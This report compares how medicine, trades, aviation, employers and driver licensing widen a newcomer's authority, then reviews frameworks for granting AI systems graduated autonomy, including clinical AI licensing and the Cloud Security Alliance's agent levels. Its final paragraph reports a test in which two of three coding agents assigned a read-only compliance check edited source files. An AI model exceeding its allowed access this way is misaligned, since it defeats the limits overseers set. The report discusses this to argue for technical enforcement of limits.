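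Many residents earn a "ready" rating for operations they have rarely or never done without a surgeon watching, and good results under supervision are weak evidence of how they would perform alone.

Counting operations, the older way to judge readiness, is not a reliable alternative. *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy* (2018) estimates how many repetitions it takes for residents to earn real independence. The targets for four common operations, including 52 gallbladder removals and 60 partial colectomies, were imprecise or higher than many residents reach, and the study recommends against using them to decide who is ready.

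### Ratings and patients' outcomes

The most direct check is how patients fare once doctors practise without supervision. The large studies of this question use milestone ratings, which US residency programmes report twice a year for every resident. Milestones are closely related to entrustment ratings, but they describe progress in general competencies such as medical knowledge or professionalism. The two overlap in the wording of their upper steps. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) describes the internal medicine scale used in the late 2010s, which ran from 0 to 4, with 3 meaning ready for unsupervised practice.

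Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. The patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and their median age was 79. About 3.5% died within seven days. The researchers compared doctors by their milestone ratings at the end of residency and their certification examination scores, adjusting for the hospital, the patients, the doctor's experience and the year.

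Milestone ratings predicted none of the outcomes the study measured. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7% higher rate of death within seven days than patients of low-rated doctors, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. By contrast, patients of doctors in the top quarter on the examination had an 8.0% lower death rate than patients of those in the bottom quarter (interval 3.1% to 13.0% lower), a relative reduction that amounts to roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Their readmissions within seven days were also 9.3% lower, but the examination did not predict readmissions within 30 days or length of stay.

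The doctors with the highest knowledge scores also called in specialists slightly more often (2.4%). This is relevant to entrustment, which depends heavily on trainees knowing when to ask for help.

This is evidence against the view that examinations miss too much of the job to decide who is safe, because a written test predicted deaths better than the judgement of people who had worked with these doctors for years. However, the two intervals overlap. The interval for the ratings includes a reduction in deaths of up to 5.2%, and the interval for the examination starts at 3.1%. The ratings also came at the end of residency, when, according to Chen and colleagues, they vary less between trainees than six months earlier. Programmes differ in strictness, so a "high" from one may be equivalent to a "medium" from another, and adjusting for the hospital where the doctor later works does not remove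 that difference. Finally, if a programme responds to low ratings with extra teaching, useful ratings will correlate less with later harm because the teaching prevents some of it.

A rating of an individual doctor can predict only a limited share of the variation in patient deaths. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the US licensing examination, found that differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying, while differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. The examination's success in Gray's study shows that some of this 5% can be predicted, but we should expect a small association at most.

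The evidence from surgery is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that Kendrick and colleagues found no association in general surgery between milestone ratings six months before graduation and complications or deaths within 30 days of an operation. Composite ratings meant to capture operative skill, professionalism and leadership showed no association either. However, Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, found an association between ratings near the end of surgical training and complication rates in the surgeons' early practice. They suggest that programmes use the ratings to find gaps to fix before graduation. One possible reason for the difference is that a composite can hide a weakness in one skill. Chen and colleagues also contrast Kendrick's result with work by Wirtalla and colleagues, who used machine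 learning to search a larger set of patterns in surgeons' last four half-yearly ratings. But searching more patterns also makes it more likely that some will be found by chance.

Ratings have done better at predicting how patients feel about their doctors. Chen and colleagues linked the professionalism and communication ratings of 1,349 doctors, mostly in family medicine, to 87,885 patient surveys from their first year of practice. Higher-rated doctors did better on all six survey questions. For example, 83.2% of patients gave the top overall score to doctors with higher communication ratings, compared with 79.7% for the others. On the questions about manner, such as listening and showing respect, the gap was about 15 places in a national percentile ranking. The study covered fewer than 3% of the trainees who finished in the years studied, because most went to work where the survey company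 had no data. Still, the result makes sense, because a supervisor sees how a resident talks to patients much as the patients do, but may never see the complications that her presence prevented.

Several of these findings come from people connected to the measure that performed well. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the examination. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* quotes his co-author Bruce Landon, of Harvard Medical School, as saying that the ratings "don't appear to be a strong indicator" of the quality of recent graduates. Researchers at the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which collects the milestone ratings, took part in both Chen's and Smith's studies. These connections are no reason to reject the figures, but replication by outsiders would be valuable.

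A similar test of true entrustment ratings in American surgery will take time. The national programme began in July 2023 and general surgery training lasts five years, so the first surgeons trained entirely under it will not finish until 2028.

### Leniency and bias

Agreement studies can only detect differences between assessors, so they miss errors that all the assessors share. The gastroscopy figures suggest that strict and lenient assessors differ only modestly, but the scores would also look reliable if all the assessors were too generous.

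Some evidence suggests that supervisors share a tendency to rate trainees generously. Ten Cate and Taylor observe that assessors promote struggling trainees by default when the evidence against them is thin. In Chen's sample, 92% of the internal medicine doctors already had a professionalism rating of 3.5 or better six months before graduation, on a rescaled five-point scale where 4 was the target for graduates. In the anaesthesia app study, trainee and supervisor chose different levels in 33% of cases, and trainees tended to rate themselves slightly less independent than their supervisors did. Each of these findings could have another explanation, since most residents may be good and some may be modest.

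Judgements from outside the training programme help to distinguish between the explanations. Lazar and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of directors of surgical fellowships, the further training that many surgeons take after residency. The directors considered nearly 40% of their new fellows clinically unprepared, although all of them had just graduated from residency. In another survey, 90% of younger surgeons said they had been ready for practice, while senior surgeons thought more than half of their younger colleagues had not been. These are opinions, and senior surgeons may always have thought this about junior ones, but they suggest that the people who sign off trainees use different standards from the people who work with them next.

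Knowing how senior a trainee is may also distort a rating. Researchers often treat a rise in entrustment ratings with experience as evidence that the ratings are valid, as Weller's and Lister's studies do. *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* reports the same rise among nurses and other non-physician clinicians in brain intensive care, but cautions that assessors may be responding to the experience itself. The raters knew whom they were rating. A supervisor who expects more from a third-year resident may rate the same performance higher, so ratings could rise every year even if nobody improved.

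The same mechanism could produce unfair differences between groups. In Chen's sample, 83% of women had a professionalism rating of 3.5 or better, compared with 79% of men, yet patients' scores did not differ significantly by the doctor's sex on any of the six questions. Supervisors may be rewarding women for fitting an expectation, or may be seeing conduct that the surveys don't cover. Specialty could also explain the difference, because supervisors in obstetrics gave higher ratings than those in family medicine, and obstetrics may have had a larger share of women.

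### Committees and repeated observation

Defenders of entrustment can answer much of this by pointing out that nobody should promote a trainee based on one rating. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* acknowledges that supervisors' gut feelings about similar learners differ, but describes formal decisions as made by a team using many pieces of evidence. The Canadian Royal College's *Workplace based assessment* likewise leaves promotion to a committee. In Minnesota, trained faculty committees look at a student's ratings across all the required placements and cannot entrust a task based on only one. *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform* describes a national system in Taiwan, where committees at 35 ear, nose and throat programmes twice submitted a single supervision level for each resident and task in 2025.

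The gastroscopy formula supports the defenders up to a point, because nine assessors who each watch one case are far more dependable than one assessor who watches nine. But a committee may have few ratings to pool. In American surgery, Diaconescu and colleagues' count works out to roughly one rating per resident for each of the 18 tasks over two years. Lister and colleagues recall that after the national pilot of the 13 core tasks for medical students, the entrustment data varied so widely that no participating school felt ready to use it for promotion or graduation.

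Pooling ratings also does not remove errors that raters share. If every rater knows the resident's year, or has only seen her with a surgeon in the room, the average is distorted in the same way as each rating. Committees already decide the milestone ratings that American programmes report, so Gray's results are evidence about committee judgement as well as that of individual supervisors.

Rotthoff, Kadmon and Harendza (2021), in *It does not have to be either or!*, defend expert judgement for a different reason. An examiner can standardise a simple task such as taking blood, but there are often several good ways to manage a complicated patient. A checklist that makes the scoring consistent also makes the test less like the job. They conclude that the more complex the task, the more an assessment has to rely on the assessor's judgement. They also want to make that judgement more consistent,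 and cite a selection test for flight-school applicants in which specific descriptions of behaviour led observers to give similar ratings for teamwork and decision-making.

Their argument explains why a written examination can't replace observation, but it doesn't show that the observers are right. Weller and colleagues are more cautious and consider their ratings reliable enough to count towards high-stakes decisions when combined with other evidence on the trainee. The seven-institution analysis concluded that its ratings did not consistently justify such decisions. Gray's findings suggest that the other evidence should include a test that every candidate takes under the same conditions.

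## How do trades, aviation and employers widen a newcomer's authority?

Medicine leaves entrustment mostly to teachers and committees who know the trainee. Other fields rely more on rules, such as set hours, fixed tests, named machines and financial limits. Few have studied how well their sign-offs predict safe work, but their rules are often more exact about what a newcomer may do and when the permission ends.

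### Apprenticeship in the United States

An apprentice learns a trade through paid, supervised work and classroom instruction. In the United States, the organisation that runs the programme, called the sponsor, registers it with the federal Department of Labor or a state agency. The apprentice signs an agreement with the sponsor or employer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the agreement must state the hours the apprentice will work, the skills they will acquire, or both.

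The U.S. Department of Labor's current guidance, *Registered Apprenticeship Training Approaches* (2026), gives sponsors three ways to decide when an apprentice has finished. In a time-based programme, the apprentice works at least 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work) on the tasks in a written schedule. In a competency-based programme, the apprentice finishes after demonstrating the skills in the schedule, which the sponsor checks with written and hands-on tests, however long that takes. A hybrid programme requires both a minimum number of hours and a demonstration of the skills.

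The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) already included these three approaches, but the department loosened the guidance on them in March 2026. It dropped a 12-month minimum for competency-based programmes, a 50% cap on credit for earlier experience, and a rule that an apprentice had to work under the sponsor for at least six months before receiving a certificate. The department dropped these limits because the regulation doesn't contain them. But a minimum time also protects against sponsors who certify people too early. The department now recommends instead that registration agencies read the paperwork carefully when someone finishes in under six months.

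The registration agency issues the certificate after the sponsor certifies and documents that the apprentice has met the programme's requirements, so the agency relies on records from the organisation that trained the apprentice. In a time-based programme, the sponsor's certification mostly confirms that the apprentice has worked the hours under supervision. Sponsors must also review every apprentice's performance periodically, so they should notice someone who isn't learning. Still, hours are a cruder measure than operation counts, which turned out to be a poor guide to surgeons' readiness.

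A sponsor that credits an apprentice with earlier experience must pay the wage for the higher step, which gives sponsors a reason not to grant too much credit. The same rule could tempt a sponsor to hold back a capable apprentice to keep paying the lower wage.

A completion certificate records that someone has finished training, but for some trades state law sets when a trainee may work alone. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.28.161* lets an electrical trainee who has completed or is enrolled in an approved programme work without direct on-site supervision during the last six months of the required experience. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Electrical trainee* describes a six-month certificate for people nearly ready to take the journey-level exam, the test for becoming a fully qualified electrician. The certificate can't be renewed, so a trainee can't use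 it to work alone indefinitely without passing the exam.

Washington also holds employers responsible for the accuracy of trainees' records. Trainees outside approved apprenticeships must submit notarised statements of their hours signed by their employers, and under the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *WAC 296-46B-942 Training Certificate* (2025) an employer can face a penalty for a false or inaccurate one. A surgeon who rates a resident too generously normally faces no such penalty. The rule covers only the reported hours, however, so an employer who truthfully reports 2,000 hours of poor work would not be penalised.

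Federal workplace safety rules divide authority more finely, by equipment. According to a note quoted in ISHN's trade-press article *Who is a qualified worker*, a worker is likely to be qualified on some equipment and unqualified on other equipment. A trainee who has shown that he can do certain duties safely also counts as qualified for them while a qualified person directly supervises him. His legal status therefore depends on that supervision, much as a resident at level 2 may operate only with a surgeon in the room.

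### England's end-point assessment

About a decade ago, England separated the people who train apprentices from the people who judge them, and it is now partly reversing the change. *End-Point Assessment Reform* (Morris, 2025), a report to the Gatsby Foundation, a charity, explains why the two were separated. Under the old system, apprentices collected qualifications during training, and the training provider ran the assessments. A government-commissioned review that began in 2012 found that apprentices could pass each part without being able to do the whole job. Doug Richard, its leader, recommended an independent test of the whole job at the end.

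That test is the end-point assessment, which shares the abbreviation EPA with entrustable professional activities. The employer must first sign the apprentice off as competent, a step known as the gateway. Then an organisation that neither employed nor trained the apprentice tests him using at least two methods, such as watching him work and interviewing him. The employer has observed the apprentice for months in one workplace, while the assessor sees him only briefly but has no stake in the result. Morris gives an average price of £1,004 for assessments regulated by Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, against £72 for other vocational qualifications.

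In February 2025 the government announced a looser system of apprenticeship assessment. The changes appear in the Department for Education's *Changes to apprenticeship assessment, 2025 to 2026* (2025) and in Ofqual's *Regulatory framework for Apprenticeship Assessment* (2026).

| | End-point assessment | Revised assessment |
|---|---|---|
| When tests take place | After the employer's sign-off | During the apprenticeship or towards its end |
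| Who sets the tests | An independent assessment organisation | An independent assessment organisation |
| Who marks knowledge and skills | The assessment organisation | The assessment organisation marks some; the training provider may mark others |
| Who judges behaviour at work | The employer at the gateway, then the assessment organisation | The employer alone |

The Department for Education wanted to remove duplication after people in the sector told a 2024 review that the old process was complex, burdensome and slow. It also argues that employers are best placed to judge behaviour because they see apprentices at work. This is plausible, and supervisors' ratings of doctors' manner did predict how patients later felt about those doctors. But under the new rules neither the training provider nor the assessment organisation has to check the employer's judgement.

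Marking by the training provider is a bigger concern because the provider gains financially when its apprentices finish. The department holds back 20% of an apprenticeship's price until completion and pays it to the provider first. The assessment organisation remains responsible for the quality of the provider's marking and must still mark some of the assessment itself. Ofqual also keeps part of Richard's remedy by expecting about half of each assessment to be "synoptic", meaning that the apprentice has to combine different skills as the job requires.

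Morris considers the reform a heavy-handed overcorrection and would have revised the most troublesome assessments one by one. Some of the people he interviewed work for organisations that sell end-point assessments, so they had an interest in keeping them. More importantly, he found no serious evaluation of what the independent test had achieved, so neither side can show whether apprentices who passed it became better workers than those who trained under the old system.

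Some respondents to Ofqual's consultation also asked how the new system would ensure tests cover safety-critical skills, because assessors may now test a sample of the listed knowledge and skills. Each assessment plan names content that every version of the test must include, and plans for risky occupations can be more detailed. But Ofqual won't routinely review an organisation's sampling before its tests go into use, so it may discover a gap only after some apprentices have qualified.

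The new rules took effect on 1 April 2026, according to Ofqual's *Apprenticeship Assessment Qualification Level Conditions and requirements*. But Skills England, the agency responsible for the revised plans, had published only about 270 of more than 700 by late October, after missing its August deadline, Camden (2026) reports in *Frustration at Skills England’s apprenticeship review slowdown*. New early years educators, who work in nurseries, for example, train under the new model only from 1 November 2026, according to FE News' *The Level 3 assessment has changed*. Until the agency finishes, a new apprentice's sign-off may depend on an independent final test in one occupation and a mixture of judgements in another. Meanwhile, the U.S. Department of Labor is encouraging American sponsors to consider end-point assessments.

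England's scheme also aims for permission that carries over between employers, which medical training often lacks. Ofqual wants apprentices to be able to show competence in "different but comparable contexts", for example with another employer. Some respondents objected that this would be hard to prove in sectors where workplaces differ a lot.

### Solo flight, type ratings and differences training

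The eCFR's *Solo requirements for student pilots* requires a student pilot to have a written logbook endorsement from an instructor who has trained him before he first flies alone. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Student Pilot Training and Limits*, the endorsement means the instructor "thinks you are competent to make solo flights".

Before signing, the regulation requires the instructor to test the student's knowledge of flight rules, the airport's procedures and the aircraft, and to go through every wrong answer with him. The student must also practise a list of manoeuvres. The list for a single-engine aeroplane has 15, including stalls, crosswind landings, approaches with a simulated engine failure and go-arounds, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. The instructor must judge the student proficient in these manoeuvres and in the make and model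 he will fly.

The permission that follows is narrow:

- It covers one make and model. A student endorsed for a Cessna 172 can't fly a Piper Cherokee alone, even if he has practised in both.
- Flying alone at night requires night training at the airport he will use and a separate endorsement.
- Longer solo trips, called cross-country flights, require further training and another endorsement, and the eCFR obliges the student to follow any limits that the instructor writes into it.
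- The endorsement is valid only if the instructor trained the student within the past 90 days.

The 90-day limit applies automatically, so a student who stops training for a season loses the permission even if the instructor forgets about him. Medical educators also recommend that entrustment decisions expire, but a hospital has to keep track of when they do. A licensed pilot also needs an endorsement to fly an unfamiliar kind of aircraft alone, but an FAA legal interpretation confirms that this endorsement has no time limit. A beginner's skills probably fade faster than a licensed pilot's.

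In most aircraft, a student flying solo is the only person on board. If the instructor has misjudged the student's readiness, the student bears most of the risk and no passenger is endangered. When a resident first treats a patient unsupervised, the same misjudgment can harm the patient. Solo flight therefore lets an instructor see how a student performs alone before the student is responsible for passengers.

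Licensed pilots face similar limits when they move to bigger aircraft. US rules require a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of jet aeroplane or large aircraft (over 12,500 pounds at take-off). Pilots earn it by passing a practical test with an examiner in the aircraft or a simulator. The captain of an aircraft that needs two pilots must also pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and one in that type every 24 months.

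Manufacturers often produce new versions of an aircraft type that share its rating. The FAA grades the differences between versions from A to E to decide how much extra training a pilot needs to move between them.

| Level | Training that the pilot needs |
|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or a manual revision |
| B | Guided instruction, such as a lecture or a computer course |
| C | Hands-on practice with a device that reproduces the changed system |
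| D | Practice of flying manoeuvres in a more capable training device |
| E | Training in a full simulator or the aircraft, normally leading to a new type rating |

The scale depends on an accurate description of what has changed, which the FAA did not get for the Boeing 737 MAX. It had set level B for pilots moving from the previous version of the 737, so they could switch without simulator training. New software on the MAX could push the nose down automatically, and it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for the training level about how that software worked. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required simulator training.

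A similar failure could occur when a supplier replaces the model behind an AI agent, because the people who decide how much retesting is needed may know less about the change than the supplier does. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down its change, since simulator training is expensive for the airlines that buy its aircraft.

### Probation and spending limits

Most employers start new staff on probation, a period during which dismissal is easier. Unlike a solo endorsement, probation covers the whole job and usually ends on a set date. Most US federal civil servants serve a year. Until 2025, anyone not dismissed by then kept the job by default. Under an executive order of April 2025, the appointment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee serves the public interest. This makes it harder for a manager to confirm someone through inattention, but a good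 employee can now lose the job because of a missed form.

Another problem with probation is that people may behave differently while they can easily lose their jobs. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) studied this using weekly observations of 545 men and 313 women over a year at a large Italian bank. The bank had hired them for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995, and they gained protection against dismissal after their twelfth week.

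In a 2001 working paper on the same 858 people, Ichino and Riphahn reported that days of absence per week more than doubled once protection began. The journal version of *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* reports a significant increase, particularly for men. The timing of the increase matters more than its size. Absence jumped, whereas Ichino and Riphahn point out that it would have risen gradually if new employees had been learning what their colleagues tolerated or easing off as their careers settled.

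The jump makes job protection the most likely cause, but everyone in the sample gained protection at the same point in their employment, so anything else the bank routinely changed after week twelve could have produced the same pattern. The extra absences weren't necessarily shirking, because some people may have come to work ill during probation and stayed at home when ill afterwards. Either way, attendance during the first twelve weeks was a poor guide to later attendance.

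Employers can also limit the amount that a person may commit. A US federal contracting officer can sign contracts for the government only within the authority given by a written certificate called a warrant. The warrant states any limits on that authority, often including a maximum sum. An officer with a $250,000 warrant can't sign a $300,000 contract, however good her judgement is. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, the appointing official has long had to consider the value and complexity of the contracts as well as the candidate's experience, judgement and character.

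A limit on each contract doesn't cap total spending. The purchasing rules forbid officers from splitting a large purchase into several small ones to stay below certain thresholds. The retailer from the first section would need a similar rule. If its agent may refund up to $50 without an employee's approval, a customer could get $200 that way by asking for five refunds of $40.

Warrants also don't have to expire. An officer generally keeps hers until the agency withdraws it, for example because she moves to another post or performs badly. Withdrawing it doesn't cancel the contracts she has already signed.

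### Graduated driver licensing

Of these schemes, graduated driver licensing has the best evidence on outcomes. New Zealand introduced it in 1987, and US states adopted it from the mid-1990s. Learners first drive only with a licensed adult. In the middle stage, they may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. The last stage is a full licence. The middle stage restricts driving in the conditions that are most dangerous for beginners and lets them practise alone in the others.

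Crashes fell where governments introduced graduated driver licensing. A Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found that, among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year after its introduction was about 15% for all crashes and about 21% for crashes with injuries. These rates count crashes per teenager rather than per mile driven, so part of the fall reflects 16-year-olds who drove less or got their licences later. The fall is still a real gain in safety, but it doesn't show that the stages made anyone a better driver.

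Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, looked at what happened when these teenagers got older. They used US data from 1986 to 2007 to compare states that restricted both night driving and passengers with states that had no graduated scheme. In the states with both restrictions, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower for 16-year-old drivers but 12% higher for 18-year-olds. For all drivers from 16 to 19 together, it was 3% lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

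One explanation is that the restrictions delay learning. A teenager who has driven little at night by 18 then has to learn without restrictions. Another is that some teenagers avoid the scheme by waiting until 18, when many states let them get a full licence without going through the middle stage. New Jersey closes much of this gap by applying its restrictions to new drivers under 21. The true increase among 18-year-olds may also be much smaller than 12%, since the lower end of the confidence interval was only 1%.

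The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If teenagers are avoiding the scheme, a state should apply it to older beginners as well. If the restrictions delay learning, the state should let learners practise in the dangerous conditions with someone beside them. Delayed learning may also be a problem in surgery, where close supervision keeps patients safer but may leave new surgeons to learn to work alone in their first job.

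### Shared features and differences from medicine

| Scheme | What the permission covers | Who signs | Limit | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's six-month certificate | Electrical work without on-site supervision | The state, which checks experience | Open only near the end of the required experience | After six months |
| Solo endorsement | Flying one make and model alone | The instructor who trained the student | No passengers; extra endorsements for night and cross-country flights | After 90 days without an update |
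| Type rating | Flying one type of aircraft | An examiner | Further training for versions that differ | The rating stays, but captains need regular checks |
| Contracting officer's warrant | Signing contracts | An appointing official | Often a maximum sum | When the agency withdraws it |
| Graduated licence, middle stage | Driving alone | The state, after a test | Night driving and passengers | When the driver reaches a set age or experience |

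Each of these schemes except probation gives the newcomer written permission for a named kind of work, and somebody identifiable is responsible for granting it. Each permission has limits, though not all permissions expire. Probation covers the whole job and may end without any decision, and in the Italian bank the early record under probation proved a poor guide.

Medicine loosens control mainly by moving the supervisor out of the room and then away. The other schemes more often remove the supervisor as soon as independent work begins and restrict the conditions of that work, such as the aircraft, the time of day or the sum of money. These restrictions are easier to check, because a logbook or a contract shows whether someone broke them. They suit work where people can name the dangerous conditions in advance. Patients are less predictable, and a simple gallbladder operation can become difficult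 after the first incision.

The other fields also rely less on the pooled opinion of teachers. A student pilot's solo endorsement needs only one instructor, whose judgement may be unreliable, since single ratings of surgeons agree poorly. But under the regulation the instructor must personally train the student and cover a fixed list of manoeuvres, and the student must pass a test with an examiner to get a full licence. In England, an independent assessor still marks part of every apprenticeship assessment that Ofqual regulates. Medical committees are often made up of people who taught the resident, although certification boards add their own examination.

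Student pilots and residents also prepare differently for trouble. A resident at level 3 can call a supervisor to take over. A student pilot flying alone can get advice by radio, but nobody else can land the aircraft, so he must practise stalls, engine failures and go-arounds before his first solo flight.

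## How have entrustment ideas been turned into rules for AI systems?

Olle ten Cate, who devised entrustable activities for medical trainees, has also helped apply the idea to AI. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, proposes that educators judge an AI tool roughly as they would a trainee, one task at a time. The task could be screening medical school applications or assessing the quality of written feedback.

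Educators would judge a tool on its ability (it does the task accurately), integrity (it is transparent and honest) and benevolence (it fits ethical principles). Ten Cate and Chen's list for trainees also had humility, which includes asking for help. Integrity partly covers humility, since a tool that honestly reports doubt gives its supervisor a reason to check its work, but humility should probably be listed separately for tools too.

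*SCALES-AI*, a preprint on emergency medicine education, adds equity as a fourth quality and turns the judgement into a rating. The scale runs from 0 ("not appropriate") to 5 ("full autonomy for low-stakes tasks"), and the level determines how closely people supervise the tool and how often they audit it. Each educator rates the tool independently before the group agrees on a level, so a school can measure how closely the ratings match. Educators re-evaluate the tool if its behaviour drifts or if someone changes the model, the prompt, the source documents or the guidelines.

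### Ranking tasks by the harm of an error

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work but classifies the educational function instead of the tool. It ranks a function higher the more directly an unreviewed error would harm a learner's progress, the fairness of an assessment or a patient.

| Level | Role of the AI | Examples | Conditions |
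|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unreviewed decisions on admissions, grades or progression | Excluded for now |
| 1 | Clerical assistant | Formatting, summarising, translating | Human review; no sensitive data unless the school has approved the tool |
| 2 | Learning aid | Explanations, self-quizzing, study plans | Learners check outputs and record meaningful help |
| 3 | Simulator or coach | Digital patients, debriefing questions | Faculty define the scenario and review outputs |
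| 4 | Co-designer | Marking rubrics, question banks | Expert validation, version control, bias review |
| 5 | Decision support | Identifying learners who may need support | Local validation, audit trails, a right of appeal |

A higher level on this scale means more supervision, whereas on ten Cate's scale it means less. A tool also doesn't move up the levels by performing well. A chatbot that has explained anatomy reliably for three years is still a learning aid, and using it to identify struggling students would be a different function with stricter conditions. The scale therefore resembles the list of risks in an EPA description more than the five levels of supervision. Patil and colleagues have a reason not to compare an AI system to a developing trainee, since they point out that it does not learn from a supervisor's correction.

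They also separate the stakes from the AI's autonomy. A simulated patient can run with high autonomy because students only practise on it. Drafting a marking rubric involves little autonomy, but the rubric affects real grades, so it needs validation and an accountable reviewer. When both stakes and autonomy are high, as in automated grading, they would restrict the use or put it under formal governance.

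To introduce a tool, a school classifies the use, chooses an approved tool, validates it locally with faculty and learners, monitors it, and revises or retires the activity when the evidence or the model changes. Each activity has a named owner, and the school records the model, settings and prompts. Patil and colleagues don't say how well a tool must perform to pass local validation, so two schools could get the same results and reach opposite decisions. Their exclusions are easier to enforce because a school can check whether a person reviewed an admissions decision.

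### Licensing clinical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that this system strains when one generative model can do many different things, and explores a licence instead for AI that helps to treat patients.

Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, compares the licensing of AI systems to a doctor's career. An AI system would first take "national board examinations" in defined competencies, then serve a "residency", a supervised pilot at accredited health centres. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which of those functions to allow, much as hospitals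 decide which procedures a surgeon may perform.

The system would take updated tests every year, and the board would review reports of its clinical performance. After complaints, the board could put it on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. A hospital could also deactivate the system if local results fell below a threshold.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a more specific version in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients in the clinic that wants to use it. The licence would cover a defined scope in that setting and need renewal every year or two. In a rural clinic, for example, the AI might take histories and recommend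 next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

The examination mark is precise, and doctors' examination scores predicted patient deaths better than supervisors' ratings did, but that link may not hold for software. Patil and colleagues warn that a model may pass examination questions and still fail on local protocols or ambiguous accounts from patients. Bergman also considers local testing essential, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that good reports from a vendor don't guarantee good results for a hospital's own patients. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from the supervised period, but his standard for that period is only "adequate performance".

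*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial published with Bressman's article, welcomes the flexibility of licensing but calls it "a clever thought experiment". Rittenberg and colleagues object that someone would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone used it, so some central regulation would probably remain. Bressman's group largely accepts this, since its proposal would let the FDA keep its role in assessing products before they go on sale.

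Rittenberg and colleagues also find it unclear who would be liable for errors. Under Bressman's proposal, the supervising clinician and the hospital are liable while the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk, and liability shifts to the developer as autonomy increases. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but a hospital, whose committee sets the AI's local privileges, would reduce its liability by giving the AI more independence.

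The hardest objection to answer comes from Rittenberg and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could readily build the expertise to license AI that medical boards have for licensing clinicians. Bergman's answer is a new federal office, funded by developers' fees, that would set its benchmarks with help from the bodies that accredit residency programmes and hospitals. But those bodies mostly know how to judge people and institutions, and Congress would have to create the office. States are already acting without it, and Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs.

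### Job titles and promotion gates

The computer-security industry has been more willing than medicine to publish numbers. In February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *The Agentic Trust Framework*, which sorts AI agents into four levels named after jobs. Its author, Josh Woodruff, runs a company that sells help with implementing it. He chose the job titles so that organisations would think of agents as "digital employees" who earn responsibility.

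| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once approved | Approve every action | 4 weeks, with more than 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people | Receive notifications and step in if needed | 8 weeks, more than 99% accuracy and no critical incidents |
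| Principal | Act alone in an approved domain and pass on unusual cases | Oversee strategy only | None, as this is the top level |

Each promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value, a clean incident record and approval from the technical and business owners. The security team must also approve promotions to Senior, and a risk committee must approve promotions to Principal.

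The Alliance lists refunds within limits as an example of Senior work, so the retailer's agent would need four weeks as a Junior first. If it proposed 2,000 refunds a month and employees accepted just over 95%, they would have rejected almost 100. After promotion, the agent would pay such refunds and notify someone afterwards. The 95% threshold would be far too loose if most of the rejected refunds were wrong, but sensible if employees had rejected them only to reword the messages to customers.

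Reviewers can also accept inaccurate recommendations, and the Alliance names approval fatigue as a main risk at the Junior level. The minimum periods are set in weeks, regardless of the number of cases. In four weeks, a refund agent might make thousands of recommendations and an agent that orders spare parts might make a dozen.

The Alliance's one example is an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent watched for two weeks and then proposed repairs for four weeks. People approved more than 95% of the proposals without changes. The Alliance doesn't say how many proposals there were, and its account ends before the agent acts without approval, so it gives no evidence about the riskier promotions.

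Under these rules, withdrawal of autonomy is automatic. Woodruff (2026), in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, writes that any significant incident triggers demotion and that an organisation can revoke autonomy within seconds. RuleMesh, a company that sells compliance data for AI agents, writes in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026) that a critical incident sends any agent back to the Intern level, three minor incidents in an evaluation period lower an agent by one level, and a change of model resets the evaluation.

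RuleMesh also ran a small test that shows why an Intern's limits need technical enforcement, such as an account that can't edit files, rather than instructions alone. It gave three coding agents the same job of checking an application against privacy rules. The job was meant to be read-only, but two of the agents edited the source files.

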